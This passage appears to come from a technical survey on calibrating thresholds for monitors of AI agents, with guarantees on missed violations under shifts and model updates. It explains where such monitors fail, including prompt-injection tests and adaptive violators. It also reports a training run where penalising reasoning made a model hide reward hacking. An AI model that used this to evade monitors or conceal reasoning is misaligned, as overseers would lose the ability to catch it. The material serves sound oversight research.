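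To build timing into the guarantee, the operator needs one more label for each violating run. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three steps in each unsafe run they use to train a monitor: the first step s at which the risk is visible, the step at which the agent breaks the rule, and the last step h at which intervening still prevents the harm. With h marked, a loss that counts late alarms as misses is

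$$L(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max(S_1,\dots,S_h) < t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where t is the threshold. For example, take a run whose steps score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, and in which the data leaves at step 4. Its highest score is 0.9, but the score to calibrate is 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would flag this run one step too late.

Lowering the threshold can only make the first alarm earlier, so it never turns a timely alarm into a late one. The binomial bound and conformal risk control therefore apply without changes. This version assumes that the monitor reads each action before the agent carries it out and that an alarm stops the agent at once. If people need three more steps to react, the operator should also ignore the last three scores before the deadline.

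Alarms before step s are harder to classify. An alarm that ends the run prevents the harm, but only by luck. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue, the harm still happens unless the monitor raises another alarm in time. When the monitor can raise several alarms, the operator can use the highest monitor score from step s to step h as the run's score, and lowering the threshold still cannot cause a miss. But if the reviewer's approval exempts the rest of the run from further review, a lower threshold may replace a useful alarm with a premature one. The loss can then rise as the threshold falls, so the operator needs a method that allows for this, such as *Learn then Test*.

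### Many transcripts from one task

Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because Opoku and Banahene's proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable with each other. The proof is the usual one for conformal risk control, with complete runs as the examples. Runs of the same task usually aren't exchangeable with runs of a new task, because they share a prompt, a set of tools and often the same trick. Violations written from a few templates raise the same problem.

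Suppose the 200 calibration violations are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. In the worst case, all attempts at a task get the same score, so there are only 20 independent examples. An operator who counted 200 would believe with 95% confidence that the miss rate was at most 5%. With 20, even if the threshold is set at the lowest score, the operator can only guarantee a miss rate of at most 13.9% at that confidence. Generating more transcripts of the same tasks doesn't help, because the bound depends on the number of independent tasks.

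*ConfGuard* (2026), which studies agents that plan machine maintenance, limits false alarms to 5% on average. This guarantee requires at least 19 independent machine histories. It doesn't apply to one of the paper's data sets, which has only two histories, and dividing them into more time windows doesn't change that. *CORA*, which limits harmful actions by mobile-phone agents, splits its data by run where it can, so that steps from the same run don't end up in both the calibration set and the test set. However, it still counts every action as a separate example.

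A simple solution is to pick one violating run at random from each task and calibrate on those. The guarantee then covers a random violating run from a random new task. If a few tasks account for most of the company's violations, the miss rate over all violating runs may be quite different. Alternatively, the operator can calibrate on whole tasks, counting a task as missed if the monitor misses any of its violating runs. That uses all the transcripts and gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

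### Sequential tests and the e-valuator

A rule based on the highest score ignores evidence that builds up slowly. Five mildly suspicious steps in a row may be more worrying than one step that scores slightly higher. Sequential tests, designed for data that arrive piece by piece, use the whole history. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies them to agents.

Their method starts from the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far,

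$$M_t = \frac{f_V(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{f_H(S_1,\dots,S_t)}, \qquad M_0 = 1,$$

where f_V is the density of score sequences in violating runs and f_H the density in harmless ones. Each new score multiplies the ratio by its own likelihood ratio given the past. In a harmless run, the average of that multiplier is exactly 1. The average weights each possible score by f_H, which cancels the f_H in the denominator and leaves f_V, and this adds up to 1. So at every step the expected next value of M equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. A nonnegative process of this kind that starts at 1 is a *test martingale*. An *e-process* is any nonnegative process that never exceeds a test martingale.

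Ville's inequality limits how high such a process can climb:

$$P_{\text{harmless}}\bigl(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\bigr) \;\le\; \alpha .$$

Here α is a limit on false alarms. In a harmless run, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. For an α of 5%, the operator therefore raises the alarm when M reaches 20. This flags at most 5% of harmless runs, however long they are and whenever the operator chooses to look or stop. If each score is twice as likely in a violating run as in a harmless one, M is 16 after four steps and 32 after five, so the operator raises the alarm at the fifth step.

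Nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a small classifier for each step on part of the calibration data. Because Ville's inequality doesn't hold for an estimated ratio, they compute the highest estimate in each of the remaining harmless runs and set the threshold with the same binomial bound as the umbrella algorithm. Their experiments cover mathematics and question answering, and they treat a run that ends in a wrong answer as a violation. On HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, they obtained the following results with a 40% limit on false alarms.

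| Rule | False alarms | Wrong runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Highest raw score, binomial bound | 12% | 36% |
| Highest estimated ratio, binomial bound (the e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The last two rows may make the ratio look better than it is, because the raw score used much less of the permitted 40%. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the version with Ville's threshold exceeded its limit on Mistral's mathematical solutions, at both 5% and 10%.

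Ville's inequality limits false alarms in harmless runs, not missed violations, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. How fast M grows in a violating run depends on how much the scores differ from those in harmless runs. If the scores are the same, M stays at 1 and the monitor misses every violation.

In a footnote, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the two hypotheses to limit misses instead. The resulting rule treats each run as a violation until the inverted ratio, f_H over f_V, reaches 1/α, and then clears it. With exact densities, it wrongly clears at most a share α of violating runs. This bound on misses requires the system to flag every run not cleared by the end, and many of those flags will come after the harm.

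It seems more useful to keep the original ratio as a suspicion score and calibrate it on violating runs. The operator takes each run's highest ratio up to step h and applies the umbrella algorithm, which accepts any score. The drawback is that estimating the ratio also requires violating runs, which the operator cannot reuse to set the threshold.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's October 2026 audit tested how well thresholds work on new data when the monitor reads a model's internal activations. The unit of data was a single input in Models Under Pressure, a single request to a language model in LASR, a case of ten attempts in AgentDojo (a test of attacks on agents that use tools), and a task template in ST-WebAgentBench (a test of agents that use a web browser). In each setting, Gao used the highest scores of harmless units to set thresholds with 95% confidence for false-alarm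 limits of 5% and 10%. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with visible text.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Harmless units in calibration | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | High-stakes input | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Refusal of a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
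| AgentDojo | Agent follows planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Agent fails at its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both limits, and no setting reached it. Adding activations did help in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 38% of high-stakes inputs, and the combined monitor caught 64%.

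The weakest results came from AgentDojo. The monitor mentioned earlier with an AUROC of 0.922 was a secondary one that averages activations over the whole request. Despite that score, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. The main activation monitor, which reads only the last position in the request, detected two of the 38 at the 5% limit.

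The size of the unit explains part of this. Ten harmless attempts are more likely than one to include a high score, so the threshold has to rise. When Gao recalculated the 5% results for different numbers of attempts per case, the text-only monitor's detection rate fell from 36% with one attempt to 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The number of unsafe cases also grew, from 14 to 38, so the fall may not be due to the number of attempts alone.

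Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate also failed on AgentDojo. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets had different user tasks, and a certificate doesn't cover changes after calibration.

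Gao couldn't set a threshold on ST-WebAgentBench because the 23 harmless templates fell short of the minimum sample size, which is 29 for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. The test data had 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs but only 28 harmless templates, so counting steps can make the sample look larger than it is. Without a certified threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly declined to report this as a false alarm rate of zero.

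These limits are all on false alarms, so the detection rates don't show how well the same monitors would do under a limit on misses. The threshold would be much lower, and the false alarm rate could be far above 10%. The same method can limit misses if the two classes are swapped, but it would have the same problems. The 38 unsafe cases would be too few to certify a 5% limit, and a mismatch between calibration and deployment could break a limit on misses as it broke the limit on false alarms.

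Gao counts a case as detected if the monitor flags any of its unsafe attempts, even if it misses nine others. That definition is too lenient if each attempt can do damage, so the operator should then calibrate on single attempts, one per case, or on the lowest-scoring unsafe attempt in each case. The agent in the AgentDojo tests was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is much weaker than the agents companies now use, so the percentages may not generalise.

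### Separate thresholds for the fields of a tool call

A single step can also contain several decisions. A payment call has fields for the account and the amount, and an email has a recipient and a body. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* sorts such fields into roles, including *target* (where an action goes), *credential*, *command* and *content*, and gives each role its own threshold.

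A single limit on the average rate of missed violations across all fields can hide a high rate in the dangerous ones. If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the overall limit is α, the rate in that role can reach α/p before the average exceeds α. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the main tests, so a 1% overall limit would allow missed violations in about 8% of target fields. In an extreme case on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on tool-using agents, the system had a 10% overall limit and let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but these included every attacked target field. Giving dangerous fields more weight in a single average didn't reliably solve the problem.

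Conformal risk control sets the separate thresholds, using each role's calibration fields. There were between 145 and 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credential fields, and none in some data splits. The method therefore pools any role that is too rare with the other high-risk roles and sets one threshold for the group.

Pooling brings back a milder form of the original problem. The 1% limit holds for the pool as a whole, so if credentials made up 5% of it, up to 20% of them could be missed violations. The tests found no missed violations among credential fields, but establishing a 1% limit for credentials alone with high probability would require about 300 such fields, and there were about 91 across all six models.

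The following results come from replaying recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo.

| | Attacked runs where a high-risk field got through | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One limit for all fields | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
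| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The separate limits stopped all of these attacks, but rejecting flagged calls cut task completion by almost three-quarters. Restoring the value the user had asked for, where the system knew it, recovered much of the loss. The models are from 2025 or earlier. A replay also can't show whether a live agent would find another way to finish a task after a rejection.

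The main limits in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* apply to all fields of a role, attacked or not, so they also aren't limits on the miss rate. The rate over all fields was close to the miss rate in these tests because attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields. The paper shows that its method also works when calibrated only on attacked fields, which gives a limit on the miss rate.

Target fields in the same run may be correlated, so counting each one separately can overstate the sample size. The paper suggests either keeping one randomly chosen field of each role per run or counting a run as a failure for a role if the monitor misses any violated field of that role. An operator who wants a limit per run should use the second method and calibrate each role on the runs in which an attacker targeted that role.

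## When future violations differ from the calibration examples

Every guarantee so far assumes that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. A company that keeps one threshold for a year will rarely meet this condition. Its customers connect agents to new tools, its developers update the models, and eventually someone misuses an agent in a way nobody had thought of. The limit on missed violations still holds after some of these changes, but others break it, often with no visible sign.

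### Which changes break the limit

If only the base rate of violations changes, the limit on the miss rate still holds, but the workload changes. If violations at the company became ten times as common, the monitor would miss 250 runs instead of 25 and flag 8,550 instead of 4,455.

An operator who certified the omission rate has to recalculate it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* does this by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. Here each violation would get a weight of ten and each harmless run a weight of about 0.95.

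But base rates seldom change alone. If violations increase because a new email tool makes it easy to leak data, leaks also make up a larger share of violations, and the monitor may be worse at catching leaks. The limit on misses can then fail even though the monitor catches each kind of violation at the same rate as before. It can also fail if a new kind of violation appears, or if the operator widens the rule to count previously harmless runs as violations. And if the monitor reads a model's activations, updating that model can change the monitor's scores for the same violations.

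### Violations of an unseen kind

Suppose a share ε of future violations is of a kind that the calibration set lacks, while the rest resemble the calibration set. The monitor misses at most α of the familiar ones and may miss all of the others, so

$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon .$$

With α = 5% and ε = 20%, the miss rate can reach 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, or 120 of the company's 500 violations. The calibration data cannot narrow this range because they contain no information about how the monitor scores the new kind of violation.

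An operator can allow for a small ε by setting a stricter limit on the miss rate for familiar kinds of violations. To keep the overall miss rate at 5% when 2% of violations may be new, the limit for familiar kinds must be about 3.1%. At δ = 5%, this raises the minimum calibration set from 59 violations to 97. With 200 calibration violations, at most one may score below the threshold, down from four. If 5% or more of violations may be new, the operator can guarantee a 5% miss rate only by flagging everything.

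An operator who calibrates on staged violations faces this problem from the first day, because red-teamers and language models write the violations they can think of, and real agents go wrong in other ways. The Anthropic monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic data thefts and 17% of real oversteps, which gives an idea of how large ε can be. If it missed 5.7% of the familiar kinds of overstep and all of the unfamiliar kinds, the unfamiliar kinds would make up about 12% of the real oversteps. If it caught some of the unfamiliar ones, their share must have been larger. This figure is rough because it rests on only 52 real cases, but it suggests that the operator should not assume ε is close to zero.

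Zhou and Wang tested what happens to a certified limit on the omission rate (not the miss rate) when whole groups are missing from calibration. In simulations with six groups, they calibrated on three and tested on the other three, with a 10% limit and δ = 10%. With the exact binomial bound, the omission rate exceeded the limit in 27% of trials. It did not exceed the limit in any trial when both sets included all six groups.

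They found the same pattern with a detector of AI-generated images and a 20% limit on the share of fakes among the images it accepted. The outcome depended almost entirely on which image generators they had left out of calibration. The limit held in every test that included at most one of the three generators whose images were hardest to detect, and it failed in every test that included all three.

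### What model updates do to a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a developer replaces the monitored model without changing the monitor. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same probe and threshold on the model's successor. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two data sets, for a total of 18 tests.

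The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows four of the tests, with detection rates converted to miss rates.

| Update | False alarms, new rate ÷ old rate | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17 | 60.4% | 20.9% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
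| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 26.2% | 63.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 25.7% | 30.3% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Tulu-3-8B, one later training step | 0.78 | 17.5% | 22.2% | 0.987 | 0.986 |

The miss rates are high throughout because Shire and Kim limited false alarms, not misses, so the relevant result here is how much the rates changed. Misses rose in four of the 18 tests and fell in the other 14, and an operator cannot tell in advance which will happen.

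AUROC stays almost the same because it depends only on how the scores rank. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more violations fall below the threshold. Suppose a monitor's scores for violations follow a bell curve, and its threshold misses 5% of violations. If those scores drop by half a standard deviation, the miss rate rises to 12.6%, and if they drop by one, it rises to 26%.

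Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted each change in the false alarm rate from just the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. In 57 of 63 cases, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage to the ranking itself. Duan ran 2,520 tests of fixed probes on two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, cut AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, cut it by that much in 43%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

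The two papers may disagree partly because Shire and Kim report results from the best layer of each model, while Duan pools six layers. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11 at other layers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports a much more sudden collapse, at a drift of only 1% to 2%, but it simulated the drift by adding it to the classifier's inputs.

Restoring a monitor's ranking of examples does not necessarily make its threshold accurate again. Duan mapped the updated model's activations back onto the old ones and restored AUROC, a measure of ranking, in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two such maps. Both preserved AUROC, but one left the false alarm rate off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

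A simpler fix is to run the stored calibration examples through the updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts, and the false alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target on average. To limit misses instead, the operator would rescore the stored violations and rerun the umbrella algorithm, without needing new labels.

Rescoring stored violations works well when violations are things people send to the model, such as harmful prompts. It is less convincing when the model itself commits the violations, because the stored runs come from the old model and the new one may misbehave differently. Rescoring those runs corrects for shifts in their scores, but it doesn't account for kinds of violation that are missing from them.

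### Reweighting the calibration set

The operator can correct for the change if only the proportions of known kinds of violation have shifted. Suppose 90% of the company's violations used to be destructive deletions and 10% data thefts. At the current threshold, the monitor misses 3% of deletions and 23% of thefts, which is 5% of violations overall. If thefts then rise to 30% of violations, the overall miss rate becomes 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 23% = 9%.

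Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight w equal to its future frequency divided by its frequency in the calibration set. A theft here has a weight of 3 and a deletion a weight of 7/9, or about 0.78. For a limit on the average miss rate, the operator picks the highest threshold t for which

$$\sum_{i:\,S_i<t} w_i \;+\; w_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \alpha\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Bigr),$$

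where S_i is the score of calibration violation i and w_new is the weight of the next violation. Using the largest weight for w_new is always safe. If the calibration set has 180 deletions and 20 thefts, the violations below the threshold can have a total weight of 7.15. That leaves room for nine deletions, or for two thefts and one deletion. The unweighted rule would allow nine violations of any kind.

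The weights make the result depend heavily on a few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 138 here instead of 200. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a 10% limit on errors. Changing the mix of test cases raised the error rate to 17.8%, and weighting brought it back to 9.2%. Results varied more between trials than without the shift, by about as much as the smaller effective sample size would predict.

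A high-probability guarantee requires more calibration violations. One simple method keeps each violation with probability equal to its weight w divided by the largest weight. The remaining violations are an independent sample from the new mix, so the umbrella algorithm applies to them. In the example, the operator keeps all 20 thefts and about 47 of the 180 deletions. The total of about 67 is just over the 59 needed for a 5% limit, so none of them may score below the threshold.

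*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares this kind of random sampling with two alternatives and finds conditions under which each does best. In the paper's example, one group has a weight of 21. A bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though almost all the other examples have weights close to 1.

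Learning the weights is harder. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and use its predicted odds as weights. This needs no labels and worked about as well as using the true weights, but their data had only five features. A monitor's inputs are long transcripts, and 99.5% of the new ones are harmless.

Weights estimated from all traffic are still correct for violations if any given input is as likely to be a violation as before and the calibration violations come from the old traffic. The first condition would hold if thefts rose only because more customers connected their agents to email, but not if outsiders had found a new way to trick the same agents. Red-team examples don't meet the second condition because they don't come from the old traffic.

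Wrong weights give a wrong limit. If the company believed that thefts had risen only to 20%, it would calculate a miss rate of 7% instead of 9%. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, at any fixed threshold, the error in the estimated loss is at most the average error in the weights, but an operator usually can't measure the weights' error. No finite weight can represent a kind of violation that never occurs in the calibration set.

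### Bounds for a change of limited size

An operator may be willing to say how much violations will change without being able to say in what way. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between them. In the example it is 0.2, because thefts go from 10% of violations to 30%. The monitor missing a violation is one such event, so the probability of a miss can rise by at most 0.2, from 5% to 25%.

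Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that doesn't require the calibration examples to share one distribution or to be independent. The operator fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each example in advance, and the average miss rate is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

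Z is the sequence of examples, including the next one, and Z^i is the same sequence with example i and the next one swapped. If the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the next example. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on this result for other kinds of loss.

The bound is useful mainly for changes over time. If each example gets ρ times the weight of the next more recent one, with ρ below 1, older examples count for less. After a sudden change k examples ago, the average miss rate then exceeds α by at most ρ^k. Barber and colleagues applied such weights with ρ = 0.99 to 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 10% limit on errors, the error rate was 14.8% without the weights and 11.0% with them.

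Violations are too rare for a monitor to discount older ones this quickly. With a 5% limit, the weights must add up to at least 19, or the rule flags everything, so ρ must be at least slightly above 0.95. At ρ = 0.96, a change 100 violations ago adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the limit, but a change 50 violations ago can add up to 13. At that setting, the 33 most recent calibration violations must all score at or above the threshold, which means many false alarms. 100 violations is also a fifth of all the violations in the company's 100,000 runs, and most of those runs are unlabelled.

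A different approach sets the threshold for the worst distribution within some range. Barber and colleagues attribute to Cauchois and colleagues a method that puts a limit on the *f-divergence* between the old and new distributions. This is a family of distance measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the miss rate was p and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is at most ρ, then the new miss rate is at most the largest q for which

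$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \rho .$$

In the example the divergence is 0.154, so a miss rate of 5% could rise to 21%. To keep the new rate at 5%, the operator would have to certify a miss rate of 0.09% on the old distribution, which takes about 3,400 violations. The bound is so pessimistic because it covers the case where the monitor misses every kind of violation that becomes more common.

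It is often easier to bound how much more common any type of violation can become. If no type, however narrowly defined, becomes more than B times as common, the miss rate can rise at most B-fold. With B = 3, the operator needs to certify a miss rate of at most 1.7% on the old distribution, which requires 179 violations.

None of these bounds can be checked from the calibration set. Barber and colleagues say that their result is useful only to someone who already knows something about the likely change, and that no method can guarantee anything if the next example is completely unlike the earlier ones.

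### Limits for each known kind

An operator who can sort violations into kinds doesn't need to predict how common each kind will be. The overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates for each kind, weighted by how common they are, so if the monitor misses at most 5% of each kind, it misses at most 5% of any mixture of those kinds.

As with severe and lesser violations, the operator uses the lowest of the separate thresholds. All the limits then hold at the same time, and the operator doesn't have to split δ among the kinds. The lowest threshold can break a limit only if it is too high for the kind with the strictest requirement, and that kind's calibration set keeps the probability of this below δ.

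The table compares the methods on the example, with a 5% limit and δ = 5%. The middle column shows the highest miss rate possible under each assumption if the operator doesn't change the threshold.

| What the operator assumes | Possible miss rate at the old threshold | Calibration violations needed to keep 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The new mix, known exactly | 9% | about 177 |
| No sort of violation more than 3 times as common | 15% | 179 |
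| KL divergence of at most 0.154 | 21% | about 3,400 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.2 | 25% | no number is enough |
| Any mix of the two known kinds | 23% | 59 of each kind |

Separate limits seem the best choice for most monitors because they require no forecast and an operator can search specifically for examples of a rare kind. With only 20 thefts, though, the company could not certify a limit below 13.9% for them, and it would need 590 random violations to collect 59 thefts.

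The hardest kind of violation to detect also sets the threshold for everything else. Zhou and Wang tested the equivalent rule for the omission rate, using the strictest threshold that any group needed. In the simulations with missing groups, the share of trials that broke the 10% limit fell from 27% to 1%, but the share of items the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%. A new kind of violation can also score lower than all the known ones, and Zhou and Wang note that the rule has no formal guarantee for groups outside the calibration set.

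### Detecting a broken limit during use

Since no method covers every change, an operator also needs a way to detect when the limit on missed violations no longer holds. The easiest tests to run need no new labels and check only whether the monitor's scores have shifted.

After a model update, Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts and used the new mean and standard deviation to estimate the new false alarm rate, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this method flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with such a change. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two sets of scores, flagged 97% of them, but also almost half of the others.

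However, harmless prompts provide little information about missed violations. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the false alarm rate stayed almost the same while the miss rate rose by nearly five percentage points. The operator has to rescore stored violations to detect such a rise.

Watching live traffic without labels has a worse problem, because violations are such a small part of it. If thefts rise from 10% to 30% of the company's violations, they go from 50 runs in 100,000 to 150. That shifts the overall distribution of scores by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on two samples of 100,000 runs needs a shift of about 0.6 percentage points to detect a change.

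*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) illustrates how late a drift alarm can be. In tests with Llama Guard 3, its alarm went off in all ten simulated campaigns of a new type of attack, but by then the median attack rate was 11.5%. At the company, that would be more than 20 times the normal rate of all violations combined.

Labels make it possible to test the miss rate itself. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests of exchangeability, which check whether each new example ranks among the earlier ones as it would if their order were random. These tests can raise an alarm even when scores have only improved. For a monitor, it is more direct to use a betting test of the claim that the miss rate is at most 5%.

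Suppose the operator starts with one dollar and, for each new labelled violation, multiplies the money by 4.8 if the monitor missed it and by 0.8 if the monitor caught it. The average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1 at a miss rate of exactly 5%, and it is below 1 at lower miss rates. If the miss rate is still at most 5%, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

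If an unseen kind of violation has pushed the miss rate to 24%, this test raises the alarm after fewer than 20 labelled violations on average. If the rate has risen only to 9%, the same bets lose over time and the test may never raise the alarm. Smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.8 and about 0.96, suit that case, but they need well over 200 labelled violations.

A long period with few misses delays detection further. After 200 violations with only 2% missed, the small bets leave less than a cent, and the test would take about three times as long to detect a rise to 9%. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test at intervals and dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests.

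The labelled violations also have to include ones the monitor cleared, in their natural proportion, because flagged runs contain no misses. If the company finds violations by checking random runs, each one takes about 200 checks to find. On average, the company would detect the large failure after fewer than 4,000 checks and the small one after more than 40,000, so the cost of auditing largely determines how soon an operator learns that the limit has failed.

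Once its alarm goes off, the procedure in *Regime-Conditional Verification* has people label new examples, retrains the probes on some of them, and scores each candidate on a separate held-out block. It accepts a candidate if its recall and rate of wrongly blocked items are close enough to their old values. If no candidate passes within the labelling budget, the procedure fine-tunes the underlying classifier as a last resort. The acceptance test compares measured rates with a tolerance, so passing it doesn't guarantee a limit on missed violations. To get that guarantee, the operator has to rerun the umbrella algorithm on violations of the new mix that played no part in choosing the repair.

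## When the violator adapts to the monitor

The changes considered so far, such as new tools and model updates, happen for reasons unrelated to the monitor. But the threshold itself shapes some violations. Someone whose requests keep failing may try a different approach, and training that penalises flagged behaviour leaves more of the behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag.

A violator who adapts to the monitor breaks exchangeability. If they choose the next violation knowing something about the threshold, that violation is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If they always choose one that scores below the threshold, the miss rate is 100%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only measures past violations more precisely.

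Recalibrating on newer violations may not help either. Let F_t(s) be the share of violations that score below s while the operator uses threshold t, so the miss rate is F_t(t). An operator who collects violations under threshold t and then moves to a new threshold u has certified F_t(u), but the miss rate will be F_u(u). These are guaranteed to be equal only if violators' behavior doesn't depend on the threshold.

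### Who adapts, and who only seems to

An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction would make the same mistake at any monitor threshold, and may not know that the monitor exists. The mix of such mistakes can change over time, but the methods for handling ordinary change still apply.

A person who can see which of their attempts the system blocks can learn about the threshold from each decision. The guarantee may hold for their first attempt, but later attempts depend on what happened to earlier ones, which breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. Keeping the threshold secret slows this learning but doesn't restore exchangeability. Outside testers have found gaps in monitors that AI companies already use, so operators should expect their own monitors to have gaps that a violator could find.

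The miss rate can also rise when no violator learns to evade the monitor. Suppose 100 new misusers arrive each month, and each commits one violation a month for as long as they have an account. The monitor catches 95 of each new group and always misses the other five, and the company bans everyone the monitor catches. In the first month the miss rate is 5%. By the twelfth month, 60 undetected misusers have accumulated, so the monitor catches 95 violations and misses 60, a miss rate of 39%.

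### Training that selects for what the monitor misses

Training can do the same thing to a model's behaviour, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. If each round of training doubles the odds that the monitor misses a violation, a miss rate of 5% becomes 9.5% after one round and 63% after five. The total number of violations may fall meanwhile, so the training can look successful.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an effect of this kind at Google, where a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

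Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The 61% is a fall in the frequency of terms related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

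A monitor that relied only on such mentions would have missed 11.2% of hacks at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure made them fall.

Ordinary training may also make reasoning harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), from OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Better base models can also do more without written reasoning. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

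Even if a developer keeps the monitor's scores out of the training reward, choosing between versions of a model by how often the monitor flags them can still favor versions whose violations it misses. It is safest to finish training and then calibrate the threshold on violations by the finished model. The developer has to find those violations by some means other than the monitor, or the calibration set will lack the ones the monitor misses.

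### Guarantees against a stated set of changes

An operator can still prove a limit on misses if they can say in advance how far a violator is able to alter a violation. This is the idea behind robust conformal methods. Let N(x) be the set of versions into which a violator could turn a violation x, including x itself. The operator gives each calibration violation its worst-case score,

$$S_{\min}(x) = \min_{x' \in N(x)} S(x'),$$

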